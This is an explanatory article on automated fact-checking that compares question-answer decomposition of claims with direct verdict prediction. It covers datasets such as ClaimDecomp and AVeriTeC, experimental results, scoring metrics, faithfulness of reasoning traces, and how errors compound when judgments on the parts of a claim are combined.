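# Question-answer decomposition versus direct verdict prediction in automated fact-checking

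## What is question-answer decomposition, and what is it compared with?

Automated fact-checking uses computer programs, today mostly large language models, to judge whether a statement holds up against evidence. Journalists at organisations such as PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, do the same work by hand, and one statement can take them several hours or even days. In direct verdict prediction, a program reads the statement with its evidence and outputs a label in a single step. In question-answer decomposition, the model writes smaller questions about the statement, answers them, and derives the label from the answers. A reader can then see from the answers which part of a statement failed, as long as the label really came from them.

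### Claims, evidence and verdicts

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides automated fact-checking into three stages. Claim detection picks out claims worth checking. Evidence retrieval looks for relevant material, such as news reports, tables or encyclopedia articles. Claim verification then assigns each claim a label, called the verdict, and ideally justifies it. Question-answer decomposition belongs mainly to claim verification, though the questions can also serve as search queries for evidence retrieval.

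Verdict labels vary between datasets. The smallest set has two labels. Guo and colleagues prefer to call these "supported" and "refuted" rather than "true" and "false", because a system often assumes its evidence is correct and can only report whether the claim agrees with it. Many datasets add a label for claims that the evidence does not settle, usually "not enough information" or "not enough evidence". AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations, has a fourth label for conflicting evidence, and PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale from "pants on fire" to "true".

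A Facebook post of 31 January 2021 shows how much a single claim can contain. Its author alleged that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock one day before President Biden signed an order making all federal vehicles electric. PolitiFact's verdict, which Kertscher (2021) explained in *Facebook post misrepresents Pelosi stock trade, Biden policy on electric vehicles*, was Mostly False. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, then included the claim in ClaimDecomp, their dataset of political claims broken down into yes-no questions. Their annotators worked from one paragraph that summed up PolitiFact's reasoning, and they wrote three subquestions (the last one slightly shortened here):

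- Were the stock purchases improper insider trading? *No.*
- Does the executive order Biden signed require all federal vehicles to be electric? *Unknown.*
- Did Pelosi buy $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before Biden signed an order on electric vehicles? *Unknown.*

"Unknown" means that the paragraph does not contain enough information to answer the question. This paragraph states that the post misrepresented both the purchases and Biden's policies, but it does not explain how. Two unknowns out of three is unusual, because "unknown" makes up 6 to 11 percent of the answers in the dataset, depending on the split.

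### Four routes to a verdict

The four methods differ in what the model writes between the input and the verdict, and in the model's context, which is the text it can use as it writes.

| Method | Input and output |
|---|---|
| Direct verdict prediction | claim + evidence → verdict |
| Chain of thought | claim + evidence → free-form reasoning → verdict |
| Question-answer decomposition in one context | claim + evidence → question 1, answer 1, question 2, answer 2, … → verdict |
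| Factored decomposition | claim → list of questions; then, in a fresh context for each question, question + evidence → answer; then claim + questions + answers → verdict |

Under direct verdict prediction, the model receives the Facebook claim and PolitiFact's paragraph and outputs only "refuted". The single judge in Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, works this way. It makes one call to a model with its reasoning output switched off and returns one of four verdicts.

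With chain of thought, the model writes free-form reasoning steps before giving a verdict. It might write that the paragraph denies improper trading and calls the post a misrepresentation, then conclude that the evidence refutes the claim. It can reach this verdict without mentioning the date of the purchase or the scope of the order.

Question-answer decomposition in one context imposes a form on that reasoning. The model writes the insider-trading question and answers "no", writes the question about the order and answers "unknown", does the same for the date, and then gives its verdict. Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, write the resulting record, or trace, as

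$$\tau = (t_0, q_1, a_1, t_1, \dots, q_n, a_n, t_n, v),$$

where each $q_i$ is a question, each $a_i$ its answer, each $t_i$ a stretch of free reasoning, and $v$ the verdict. Their system must ask at least two questions. It has only two verdicts, supported and refuted, so it can answer "I don't know" to a single question but cannot return that as its verdict on a claim. Because everything sits in one context, the model still sees the whole claim, and all it has written so far, while it answers each question.

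In factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question, so that a misleading hint in that question cannot affect the answers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) describe three stages in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. The model first drafts a list of subquestions, some of which may refer to the answers to others. It then answers the subquestions that don't depend on others, copies those answers into the subquestions that refer to them, and repeats this until it signals that it has enough information. In the last stage, recomposition, it reads the original question again with all the subquestions and answers, and decides. Their tests used multiple-choice questions that a 2023 model answered from memory. Checking a claim against evidence also requires putting the evidence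 into every context.

The Pelosi questions show two problems with answering questions in separate contexts. "Were the stock purchases improper insider trading?" makes no sense on its own because it doesn't name the buyer or the stock. Chen and colleagues did not require their questions to stand alone, since people would read them next to the claim, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw their model make the same mistake when the questions did have to stand alone. The question about the date has the opposite problem. It repeats nearly the whole claim, so a model that answers it in a separate context has in effect still seen the claim.

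Both kinds of decomposition also need a way to turn the answers into a verdict, a step known as aggregation. The verdict is not obvious from one "no" and two "unknowns". The "no" refutes the accusation that the post insinuates, while both of its literal assertions remain unresolved. A rule based only on the literal assertions would return "not enough evidence", and a rule that gives weight to the insinuation would return "refuted".

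### Statements instead of questions

A closely related method, sub-claim decomposition, splits the claim into shorter statements and judges each one separately. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) describes these sub-claims as atomic factual assertions. *VeriTrail* (2025) gives the example of the claim that Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare, which contains one statement about the acquisitions and another about their purpose. The sub-claim verdicts are usually combined with a logical "and". In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), for example, a claim counts as supported only if all of its sub-claims do.

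Much of the evidence on decomposition comes from this method, and for simple cases it probably applies to questions too. Chen and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to turn their yes-no questions into statements, with an error rate below 5 percent, so for a literal question the two formats are close to interchangeable.

They differ in other cases. Splitting the Facebook post gives statements about a purchase, an order and the day between them, but none mentions insider trading, the post's real subject. Questions can cover such implied content. In a sample of 100 claims, Chen and colleagues counted an average of 2.15 literal questions per claim and 1.02 that nobody could have posed from the wording alone. Questions can also be open, such as "When was the band formed?", and their answers are new information with no supported-or-refuted label. Even a "yes" can count against the claim if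 the question is phrased negatively.

Questions can also contain presuppositions, which are assumptions they take for granted. "Does the executive order Biden signed require…" assumes that there is one relevant order. Kertscher reports that Biden signed two that week: a "Buy American" order on 25 January, which did not mention federal purchases of electric vehicles, and a climate order on 27 January, which covered them. A model that accepts the question's assumption may answer about the wrong order. *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) presents a method for generating questions without presuppositions, but the questions were not checked by hand to confirm that they had none. A finding about sub-claims is therefore a reason to expect a similar result for questions, but that reason is weaker the more a claim depends on what it implies.

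### Where the evidence comes from

A fact-checker can work in three evidence settings: with only the claim and what the model learned in training, with a fixed set of passages, or with evidence it searches for itself. The setting alone can change the answers. Two of the Pelosi questions are unanswerable from PolitiFact's summary paragraph, but both answers become "no" with the full article. Kertscher found that Pelosi's husband, not Pelosi, made the trade, and that he bought options (the right to buy stock at a set price) rather than stock, paying between $500,001 and $1 million on 22 December, more than a month before either order. Biden had directed agencies to move towards zero-emission vehicles but had not ordered that the whole fleet be electric.

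If a study lets a decomposing system search the web but gives the direct predictor only a paragraph of evidence, the decomposing system might do better because of an article it found rather than because it decomposed the claim. A fair study must either give both methods the same evidence or let both search, and in the second case it must report that it measured searching and judging together.

Differences in evidence can affect accuracy enough to hide differences between methods. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) prompted two Llama 3.1 models, which date from 2024, for verdicts without decomposing the claims into questions. Replacing automatically retrieved evidence with passages chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. Retrieved evidence was not reliably better than the claim alone. It raised the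 smaller model's accuracy by 21.6 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 24.4 points on ClimateCheck, a dataset of social-media posts about climate. When Roy Dipta and colleagues ran eleven existing direct, chain-of-thought and decomposing methods on the same supplied evidence, the methods' average scores on the main benchmarks were all within nine points of each other.

Pavlíček and colleagues ran into the problem when they compared a single direct judge with a "Tribunal", a procedure in which several model roles propose and audit findings (it is not question-answer decomposition). Only the Tribunal could search further, so the comparison could not separate how well each method used evidence from how well it found it. They therefore started again with identical packets of evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims.

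Comparisons that use fixed evidence also leave out retrieval, which is often the hard part. On AVeriTeC, the annotated evidence already consists of questions and answers written by people, so a "direct" judge that reads it is still using a decomposition. A model can also draw on its memory even when it is given evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the annotated evidence and left only passages written for other claims, their judges and Tribunals still reached a decision on 7 to 14 percent of claims. Those decisions likely came from memory or from passages that happened to be relevant.

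A fair comparison also has to control for the prompt. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested models on scientific claims that were all false. Given the full study as evidence, GPT-5 labelled 33 percent of the claims as incorrect under one prompt and 75 percent under a more detailed one. If the decomposition prompt is carefully worded and the direct prompt is not, the wording alone could produce a gap that large.

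### Scoring verdicts

Plain accuracy, the share of claims with the right verdict, misleads when one label is much more common than the others. Two other measures correct for this. Balanced accuracy takes each label in turn, computes the share of its claims that the system got right, and averages those shares. Macro-F1 averages a score called F1 over the labels. For a single label,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

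where $TP$ is the number of claims that rightly received the label, $FP$ the number that wrongly received it, and $FN$ the number that should have received it and did not.

In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, 80 are refuted and 20 are supported. One program answers "refuted" every time. Another reads the evidence and correctly labels three quarters of each group.

| | Always "refuted" | Reads the evidence |
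|---|---|---|
| Refuted claims right (of 80) | 80 | 60 |
| Supported claims right (of 20) | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

The useless program has higher accuracy than the program that reads. The program that reads has a lower macro-F1 than balanced accuracy because 20 of its 35 "supported" verdicts are wrong, and these false positives lower the F1 score for that label.

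In the earlier experiments of Pavlíček and colleagues, the direct judge was right on 50 of one hundred claims and 39 of another hundred, while always answering "refuted" would have been right on 66 and 60. The larger Llama model used by Usmanova and colleagues, given retrieved evidence on AVeriTeC, had an accuracy of 70.8 percent but a macro-F1 of 43.2, so results in different measures are not comparable. With two labels, guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50 percent.

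### Right, grounded, faithful

All these scores measure only the verdict, which is correct if it matches the reference label. A trace can also be judged on groundedness and faithfulness, which people often confuse with correctness. An answer is grounded if the cited evidence supports it. A trace is faithful if its written questions and answers actually produced the verdict. Guo and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation sounds.

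For the Pelosi claim, a model could fail on groundedness, verdict accuracy or faithfulness separately. If it has only the summary paragraph and answers the question about the date with a firm "no", the answer is true but ungrounded, because nothing in the paragraph supports it. If it gives the annotators' answers, which are all grounded, an overly literal rule could still turn them into the wrong verdict, "not enough evidence". If it saw PolitiFact's article in training, it could predict "refuted" from memory and write three correct, grounded answers that play no part in the decision. The verdict would be correct but the record would be unfaithful, and a reader could not tell this from the text.

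Experiments on direct verdicts with cited sentences have found something close to the last case. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on FEVER, a dataset of claims checked against Wikipedia. The model chose the right label for 96 percent of claims, and for 94 percent it also cited at least one of the right sentences. They then deleted the sentences it had cited and ran the model again. If it had depended on those sentences, it should have switched to "not enough information", but it kept 89 percent of its original accuracy, and still did after four rounds of deletion.

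Part of that may be because the model's training examples never called for "not enough information", and because early in the process other sentences in the document could still have supported the claim. But a second version, trained to abstain when the evidence was missing, also started at about 96 percent accuracy and lost 99 percent of that accuracy after the first deletion. Initial accuracy therefore doesn't show how differently the two models behave once the evidence is gone.

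Grading the written reasoning more closely does not solve this. *Beyond Verdicts* scores verdicts and reasoning separately, and accepts reasoning that differs from a human expert's if it is still grounded and sufficient. That is a sensible test of whether an explanation is good. Whether the model used the explanation is a causal question, so testing it requires an intervention, such as changing an answer in the trace and checking whether the verdict changes.

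## Can a model ask the questions that settle a claim?

A set of questions can settle a claim only if it covers everything the verdict depends on, a requirement Chen and colleagues call comprehensiveness. They also want the set to be concise, with no repeats or minor variants, and each question to be relevant, so that its answer changes what a reader believes about the claim. These requirements conflict. A model that writes thirty questions will probably cover the claim, but most of the answers won't matter, and each could introduce an error.

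It is hard to test whether a question is relevant to a claim. One option is to delete its answer and see whether the verdict changes, but this test can miss relevant questions. With PolitiFact's full article as evidence, all three answers about the Pelosi claim are "no", and deleting any one of them still leaves the claim refuted. The questions were still worth asking, because nobody knew beforehand that all three answers would be "no". Another option is to ask a language model to rate each question's relevance, but it can rate irrelevant questions too highly. When Roy Dipta and colleagues tried this, the model gave nearly every question about 0.9, including tangential ones and ones that led to a wrong verdict. They instead trained their system with a version of the deletion test that gives half credit when removing an answer leaves a correct verdict unchanged.

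### Yes-no questions and open questions

Researchers disagree about whether to use yes-no questions. *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) introduced QABriefs, a dataset for which crowdworkers read a claim and its fact-checking article, then wrote two to five questions that retraced the fact-checkers' work. The instructions discouraged yes-no questions. *Varifocal Question Generation for Fact-checking* (2022) argues that fact-checking questions don't usually have yes-no answers, and that nobody knows in advance what information to search for. Chen and colleagues, however, chose yes-no questions for ClaimDecomp because the answers bear directly on the verdict.

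The two datasets share some claims, including one from a 2018 television ad that Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman, had taken $36,550 from payday lenders and would let them exploit soldiers. The QABriefs questions include what payday lenders are and what percentage of US troops use one. The ClaimDecomp questions include whether Barr received the money and whether he voted to weaken restrictions on the lenders. For 42 shared claims, Chen and colleagues had five crowdworkers rate how much knowing the answers would help them judge the claim, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (enough to judge it accurately). The ClaimDecomp questions averaged 3.60 and the QABriefs questions 2.88.

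The difference is clear, but it doesn't show that yes-no questions are better in themselves. ClaimDecomp's annotators had experience in literature or politics and worked from the one paragraph that explained PolitiFact's verdict, while the QABriefs workers read whole articles. The raters also saw the questions without answers, so they had to guess how useful the answers would be.

The answer to a yes-no question can also leave out useful information. "No" is a correct answer to whether Pelosi bought the Tesla stock, but asking who made the trade and when reveals that her husband bought options in December, which suggests what to check next.

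### What the claim leaves out

To build ClaimDecomp, Chen and colleagues collected 6,859 claims from PolitiFact. They removed claims with three or fewer verbs, since short claims often depend on a single statistic, such as the number of undocumented Canadians in the US. They also removed claims without a paragraph justifying the verdict. Eight freelancers annotated 1,200 of the remaining 1,494 claims, with two people working on each claim. They wrote 6,555 subquestions, or about 2.7 per person per claim.

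Across 50 claims, an average of 18.4 percent of the questions in one set had no counterpart in the other, which the paper regards as high agreement. This agreement is probably due in large part to the shared paragraph, which showed both annotators what had mattered to PolitiFact. Two people starting from the claim alone might agree much less.

In their sample of 100 claims, they also sorted the implied questions, which nobody could pose from the wording alone, into four kinds:

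| What the question requires | Share of implied questions | Claim | Implied question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 38.8% | The market crashed when Obama was elected and rose for Trump | Did Obama cause the crash? |
| Context | 37.6% | Voting by mail has thousands of people signing ballots "all over the place" | Do mail-in ballots carry a greater risk of fraud? |
| Implicit meaning | 16.5% | Pelosi bought Tesla stock the day before Biden's order | Was it improper insider trading? |
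| Statistical rigour | 7.1% | No other country has as many gun deaths as the US | Does the US also have the highest rate? |

The gun-death claim shows why these questions matter. A large country can have the most gun deaths without having the highest rate, so the claim could match the raw count and still be misleading. A fact-checker that asked only literal questions would report it as supported.

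### Good questions need evidence

Chen and colleagues trained T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to write the questions. One version wrote the whole list in a single sequence, and the other produced one question at a time through repeated random sampling, which often gave the same question in slightly different words. The model had to write exactly as many questions as the annotator had, so it could not improve its score by writing more. One of the researchers judged how many of the 146 human-written questions for 50 claims had an equivalent in the model's list.

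| What the model read | How it wrote | All questions recovered | Literal | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | One list | 58% | 74% | 18% |
| Claim | Repeated sampling | 43% | 59% | 11% |
| Claim and PolitiFact's justification | One list | 81% | 95% | 50% |
| Claim and PolitiFact's justification | Repeated sampling | 52% | 72% | 18% |

Judging from these percentages, only about 45 of the 146 questions were implied, so the 18 percent is roughly eight questions. Most of those needed domain knowledge. The measure is also a bit harsh because it gives no credit for good questions that the annotators didn't think of, and the model produced some of these, according to the paper.

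The justification helped the model a great deal, but the annotators had used the same paragraph to write their questions, and an ordinary search would rarely find anything as useful. Even with the justification, the model missed half of the implied questions.

A system needs evidence to know which questions matter, but it also needs good questions to find that evidence. Chen and colleagues concluded that searching and question writing cannot run strictly one after the other. They suggested a loop in which a system retrieves background on the claim and the speaker, then writes questions from it, and a human fact-checker adds any that are missing. According to the survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024), most question-writing methods rely on prompting a model, and only a smaller subset use retrieved evidence or earlier results to write the questions.

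### Finding evidence needs good questions

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the questions helped to find evidence for the same 50 claims. They searched only PolitiFact's own article about each claim. These articles averaged 12.4 paragraphs, of which students marked three or four as directly supporting or refuting something in the claim.

GPT-3 first turned each question into a statement and its negation. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then scored every paragraph against every statement. The system kept the highest-scoring paragraphs, as many as the students had marked. The authors tried three such models, named after their training data (MNLI, NQ-NLI and DocNLI), and BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared keywords. The scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100:

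| Scoring method | Original claim | T5's questions | Annotators' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 35.2 | 41.0 | 48.8 |
| NQ-NLI | 40.9 | 38.8 | 34.5 |
| DocNLI | 36.9 | 44.7 | 59.6 |
| BM25 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 47.5 |

Random selection scored 24.9 and people scored 69.0. With DocNLI, the annotators' questions closed most of the gap between the original claim and human performance. But with NQ-NLI, both sets of questions did worse than the claim, and the annotators' questions did worst. The paper's text gives DocNLI as the exception, but its table shows NQ-NLI was. T5's questions also did worse than the claim under BM25.

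A working system would have only machine-written questions, and their benefit is small. Their best score was 44.7, compared with 40.9 for the original claim under its best method. The test was also much easier than a web search, because every paragraph came from an article about the claim.

In *QuestGen*, Setty and Setty (2024) searched the web, using the 100 ClaimDecomp claims whose questions Chen and colleagues had sorted by type. Searching with the claim alone led to a macro-F1 of 0.49 for the verdicts. Adding human-written questions raised it to 0.55, GPT-4's questions to 0.57, and questions from a small fine-tuned T5 model to 0.63. Micro-F1, which corresponds to accuracy here, was 0.61 with the claim alone. It rose only to 0.64 with T5's questions, and fell to 0.59 with GPT-4's and 0.56 with the human-written ones.

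The human questions did surprisingly poorly. Setty and Setty suggest that people ask about nuances instead of covering the whole claim, but the system's design may be a better explanation. The system used the questions only as search queries and never answered them. A classifier compared each search result with the original claim, and a majority vote decided the verdict. A page showing that the Pelosi trade was not insider trading would have had little influence on that vote, because the claim never mentions insider trading. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about full question-answer decomposition.

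### Do current models ask the implied questions?

Recent models can write questions that cover most of what a claim explicitly states. *If We May De-Presuppose* tested questions that language models wrote without any training examples, using claims from WiCE, a dataset that already divides each claim into sub-claims. The questions covered about 89 percent of the sub-claims, whichever model wrote them, as judged by another language model, Qwen3-32B. The method aimed for as many detailed questions as possible, so the result shows that the questions were comprehensive, not that they were concise. The sub-claims come from the claim's own wording, so the figure doesn't measure coverage of anything the claim only implies.

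The best evidence on what models miss comes from a 2025 competition at TREC, an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, in *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*, describe a task in which systems wrote ten questions that a reader should investigate before trusting a news article. There were 30 articles. For each one, three assessors did their own research, sometimes for hours, and one of them merged their questions into a single list. Each listed question $j$ had a weight $w_j$ of 4 ("have to know"), 2 ("good to know") or 1 ("nice to know"). Assessors gave a system's question $i$ a similarity $s_{ij}$ of 1, 0.5 or 0 to the listed question, and the score for an article was

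$$\frac{\sum_j w_j \max_i s_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial tool that searches the web, scored highest at 0.354. GPT-5 scored 0.307 with a plain prompt and 0.294 with a prompt that had it work through the article's sources and main claims before choosing its questions. The differences among the top five entries were not statistically significant, and all five missed well over half of what the assessors considered important.

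Some of that shortfall comes from the scoring. For each listed question, two similarity models picked the one or two closest questions from a system's list, and the assessors judged only those. The organisers removed compound questions after that selection, so a system could lose credit even if it had another suitable question on its list. The experts' priorities are also debatable. The sample list given to assessors marks "What is the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)?" as something a reader has to know, but it is close to the "What are payday lenders?" question that Chen and colleagues treated as mere background. Judging whether to trust a whole article also involves more questions about authors and publishers than checking one claim does. The 0.354 is therefore not comparable with T5's 18 percent.

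In the previous year's competition, assessors graded each question directly, from −1 to 4, where a 3 meant that the answer would be critical to judging the article. The best entry, built on GPT-4o, averaged 2.8. Yet when Zhang (2026) compared the models' lists with the assessors' own in *Development and Evaluation of Assistive AI Systems for Assessing News Trustworthiness*, the models' lists were less diverse and overlapped little with the assessors', so a model could write ten respectable questions and still omit the ones an expert would ask first.

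On the hardest articles, Zhang found many questions that were on topic but didn't help settle the claim, such as "Is the Dodd-Frank Act effective in encouraging whistleblowers?" Roy Dipta and colleagues encountered the same confusion between relevant and decisive questions in their relevance ratings.

There is less evidence for single claims. Ftouhi, Dsouza and colleagues (2025), in *OldJoe at AVeriTeC*, built a system around the model Qwen3-14B that writes four questions at once. They prompted it to write questions that are distinct, atomic and necessary to the verdict. In the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, the questions scored only 0.182 out of 1 on the official measure of evidence quality.

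A question can score that low and still be good. One claim was that leaked documents showed the Trump administration accusing the singer Billie Eilish of destroying the country. The system asked whether any official document said so. It answered "no" and explained that the Washington Post had attributed Eilish's own words about Trump to officials and later corrected the error. The literal question was enough to bring out this context because the answer included an explanation.

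Automatic scores can also miss real differences. Using an older measure based on word overlap, Ftouhi and colleagues got question scores of 0.410 or 0.411 from three models, while verdict accuracy ranged from 39 to 49 percent. Chen and colleagues had already shown that removing "all" from "Are all students in Georgia required to attend chronically failing schools?" changes the question's meaning, yet a standard measure gave the two versions a similarity score of 0.99.

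Models from 2025 seem able to cover what a claim states, but they probably still miss many of the questions that experts consider decisive. None of the 2025 tests separates literal from implied questions, so it's hard to tell how much models have improved on T5's 18 percent. GPT-5 is the newest model named in these tests, and its successors may do better.

Searching for sources before writing questions does not reliably solve the problem either. The TREC organisers' starter system searched a large document collection first and scored 0.226, below GPT-5 with a plain prompt and no search. ChatGPT 5 Pro's Deep Research mode, which also searches the web, scored 0.231. These systems used different models and prompts, though, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching first.

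### One list or one question at a time

A system can also avoid this circularity by asking one question at a time and using each answer to choose the next. For the Pelosi claim, it might first ask who bought the Tesla stock and when. After finding that her husband bought options on 22 December, it could ask whether Biden's plans for federal vehicles were public by then. A system that had to write all its questions from the claim alone would have no basis for asking about December.

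*Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (Malon, 2024) compared asking questions one at a time with writing them as one list before any search, using the first 200 claims of AVeriTeC's development set. For each question, the system searched the web, and GPT-4o picked the most useful result and wrote an answer from it. In the one-at-a-time version, GPT-4o then either declared the claim true or false or asked another question, up to a maximum of five. If it stopped early, the system added paraphrases of earlier questions to reach five and searched again. GPT-4o then read all five questions and answers and chose between "supported" and "refuted".

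| First question | Later questions | Verdict accuracy | Evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, all in one list | 0.705 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o, after each answer | 0.720 | 0.385 |
| Fine-tuned T5 | Fine-tuned T5, after each answer | 0.715 | 0.370 |
| Fine-tuned T5 | GPT-4o, after each answer | 0.750 | 0.495 |

Malon reports that follow-up questions raised accuracy by 0.045, or nine claims out of 200, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows. But those two systems also differ in which model wrote the first question. When GPT-4o wrote every question in both versions, follow-ups gained only 0.015, or three claims, which could easily be chance. The other six claims came from having T5 write the first question. Follow-ups might help more after a good first question, but we can't tell from his results because he did not test a T5 question followed by a GPT-4o list.

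T5 helped with the first question because AVeriTeC's annotators usually began with a simple rephrasing of the claim, and T5, trained on their questions, learned to do the same. GPT-4o often generated a more complicated question. GPT-4o did better than T5 on the later questions, probably because they required reasoning about the earlier answers. It might therefore be sensible to start with a literal question and ask more complex ones once there are answers to reason about.

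The evidence score exaggerates T5's advantage. It gives credit only when the verdict is right and the questions and answers are close enough to the annotators' wording, which T5 was trained on. Removing the paraphrases lowered the evidence score from 0.495 to 0.225 but accuracy only from 0.750 to 0.745, which shows how much the score depends on matching. The system could stop asking questions as soon as GPT-4o judged the matter clear, with almost no loss of verdict accuracy, so follow-up questioning is a natural way to keep a set of questions concise.

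Asking follow-up questions takes longer than researching a fixed list all at once, because each question has to wait for the previous answer. An early error can also keep the system from asking the right question later. If the first search had wrongly reported that Pelosi bought the stock in late January, the system would have had no reason to ask about December.

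## How are the answers turned into a verdict?

Correct answers to good questions can still produce a wrong verdict if the aggregation step combines them badly. Aggregation can be a formula, a logical rule, a short program or another call to a language model. A formula only works with answers that can be counted, such as "yes" and "no", while a language model can combine answers of any form. However, anyone can recheck a formula's result by hand, which isn't possible with a language model's decision.

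### Counting the "yes" answers

Chen and colleagues tried about the simplest formula possible. For a claim with $N$ questions, the score is the share of questions with the answer "yes":

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = \text{yes}]$$

One rule divides the share of "yes" answers, from 0 to 1, into six equal intervals, one for each PolitiFact label. It labels a claim "pants on fire" if less than one sixth of the answers are "yes", and "true" if at least five sixths are. The rule was tested on 50 ClaimDecomp claims with human-written questions and answers, so a model's wrong answers could not affect the result.

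| Method | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 | Average distance from the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.05 |
| Share of "yes", irrelevant questions removed by hand | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Random guessing | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.68 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.31 |

The rule clearly beats guessing, and its verdict is usually within about one label of the correct one. But even with human answers, it gives the exact label for fewer than a third of the claims. One of the researchers then removed irrelevant questions, about 0.3 per claim, or roughly 15 of the 146. This alone raised macro-F1 from 0.30 to 0.46, so even a few irrelevant questions greatly lower the rule's score.

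Chen and colleagues describe three causes of error. The first is irrelevant questions. The second is that some questions matter more than others, but the formula gives them all the same weight. For example, the claim that the market crashed when Obama was elected has two "yes" and two "no" answers, which makes it "half true", but the correct label is "barely true". Whether Obama caused the crash presumably matters more than whether the percentages are right. The third is questions where a "yes" counts against the claim. If the claim is that somebody implied something, and the question is "Did this person not imply it?", a "yes" raises the score when it should lower it.

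Another problem is that the formula counts "unknown" as "no", so a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the evidence contradicts a claim or doesn't address it. The answers for the Pelosi claim were "no", "unknown" and "unknown", which gives a score of 0 and the label "pants on fire". PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False, which the dataset calls "barely true", two steps above "pants on fire". With PolitiFact's full article as evidence, both unknowns become "no" and the score is still 0. If each "unknown" counted as half a "yes", the original answers would score one third, exactly the bottom of the "barely true" interval. That would match PolitiFact's rating, but only by luck, because using the full article would return the label to "pants on fire".

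Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that when a method counts supported statements, the score also depends on how finely the system splits the claim. A claim with one true part and one false part scores one half. If the system splits the true part into three statements, the same claim scores three quarters and moves from "half true" to "mostly true".

### Requiring every part to hold

The logical "and" that most sub-claim methods use is stricter. Wang and Shu (2023), in *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, write the claim as a conjunction,

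$$C = p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_n,$$

and call it refuted if any $p_i$ is false. Splitting a true part into three no longer changes the verdict, as long as the system judges all three correctly. "Unknown" also has a natural place, although Wang and Shu use only two verdicts. A refuted part refutes the claim, and if no part is refuted but at least one is unknown, the verdict is "not enough evidence".

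Under this rule, a claim with one wrong date gets the same label as a complete fabrication. Irrelevant questions also do more harm, because one irrelevant "no" is enough to reject a true claim, while under the share rule it lowers the score only a little.

Combining judgments on sub-claims into a verdict also depends on how the claim was split. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that a system can judge every sub-claim correctly and still get the verdict wrong if the sub-claims are vague or inconsistent with the original. *VeriTrail* avoids part of this risk by giving the sub-claims to the model as context instead of verifying each one directly. It still requires support for every part of a claim before calling it "Fully Supported".

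### How errors compound

Under the all-parts rule, small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a claim has $n$ parts, the system judges each part correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. If the claim is true, the system must accept every part, which happens with probability

$$p^n.$$

If exactly one part is false, the system gets the verdict wrong only when it accepts everything. It has to miss the false part, with probability $1-p$, and judge the other $n-1$ parts correctly, with probability $p^{n-1}$. The verdict is therefore right with probability

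$$1-(1-p)\,p^{\,n-1}.$$

The average of the two is the balanced accuracy, which simplifies to $\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1+p^{\,n-1}(2p-1)\right]$. With $p = 0.9$ the results are:

| Parts | True claims right | Claims with one false part right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.910 | 0.860 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.919 | 0.824 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.934 | 0.762 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.961 | 0.655 |

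Most of the errors are on true claims. With ten parts, the system rejects about two thirds of them. It seems to get better at catching false claims as parts are added, but only because it has more chances to reject a true part by mistake. With three parts, it rejects 91.9 percent of false claims. It finds the false part in 90 percent of them, and in the other 1.9 percent it misses the false part and wrongly rejects a true one, so the verdict is correct but the trace marks the wrong part as false.

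For three-part claims, a direct judge outperforms the decomposing system if its balanced accuracy is above 0.824, so it can do better overall even if it is noticeably worse at judging whole claims than the decomposing system is at judging parts. If the direct judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.9, the decomposing system needs almost 95 percent accuracy on each part to match it, or about half the direct judge's error rate. Under this rule, decomposition improves verdicts only if the parts are that much easier to judge than the whole.

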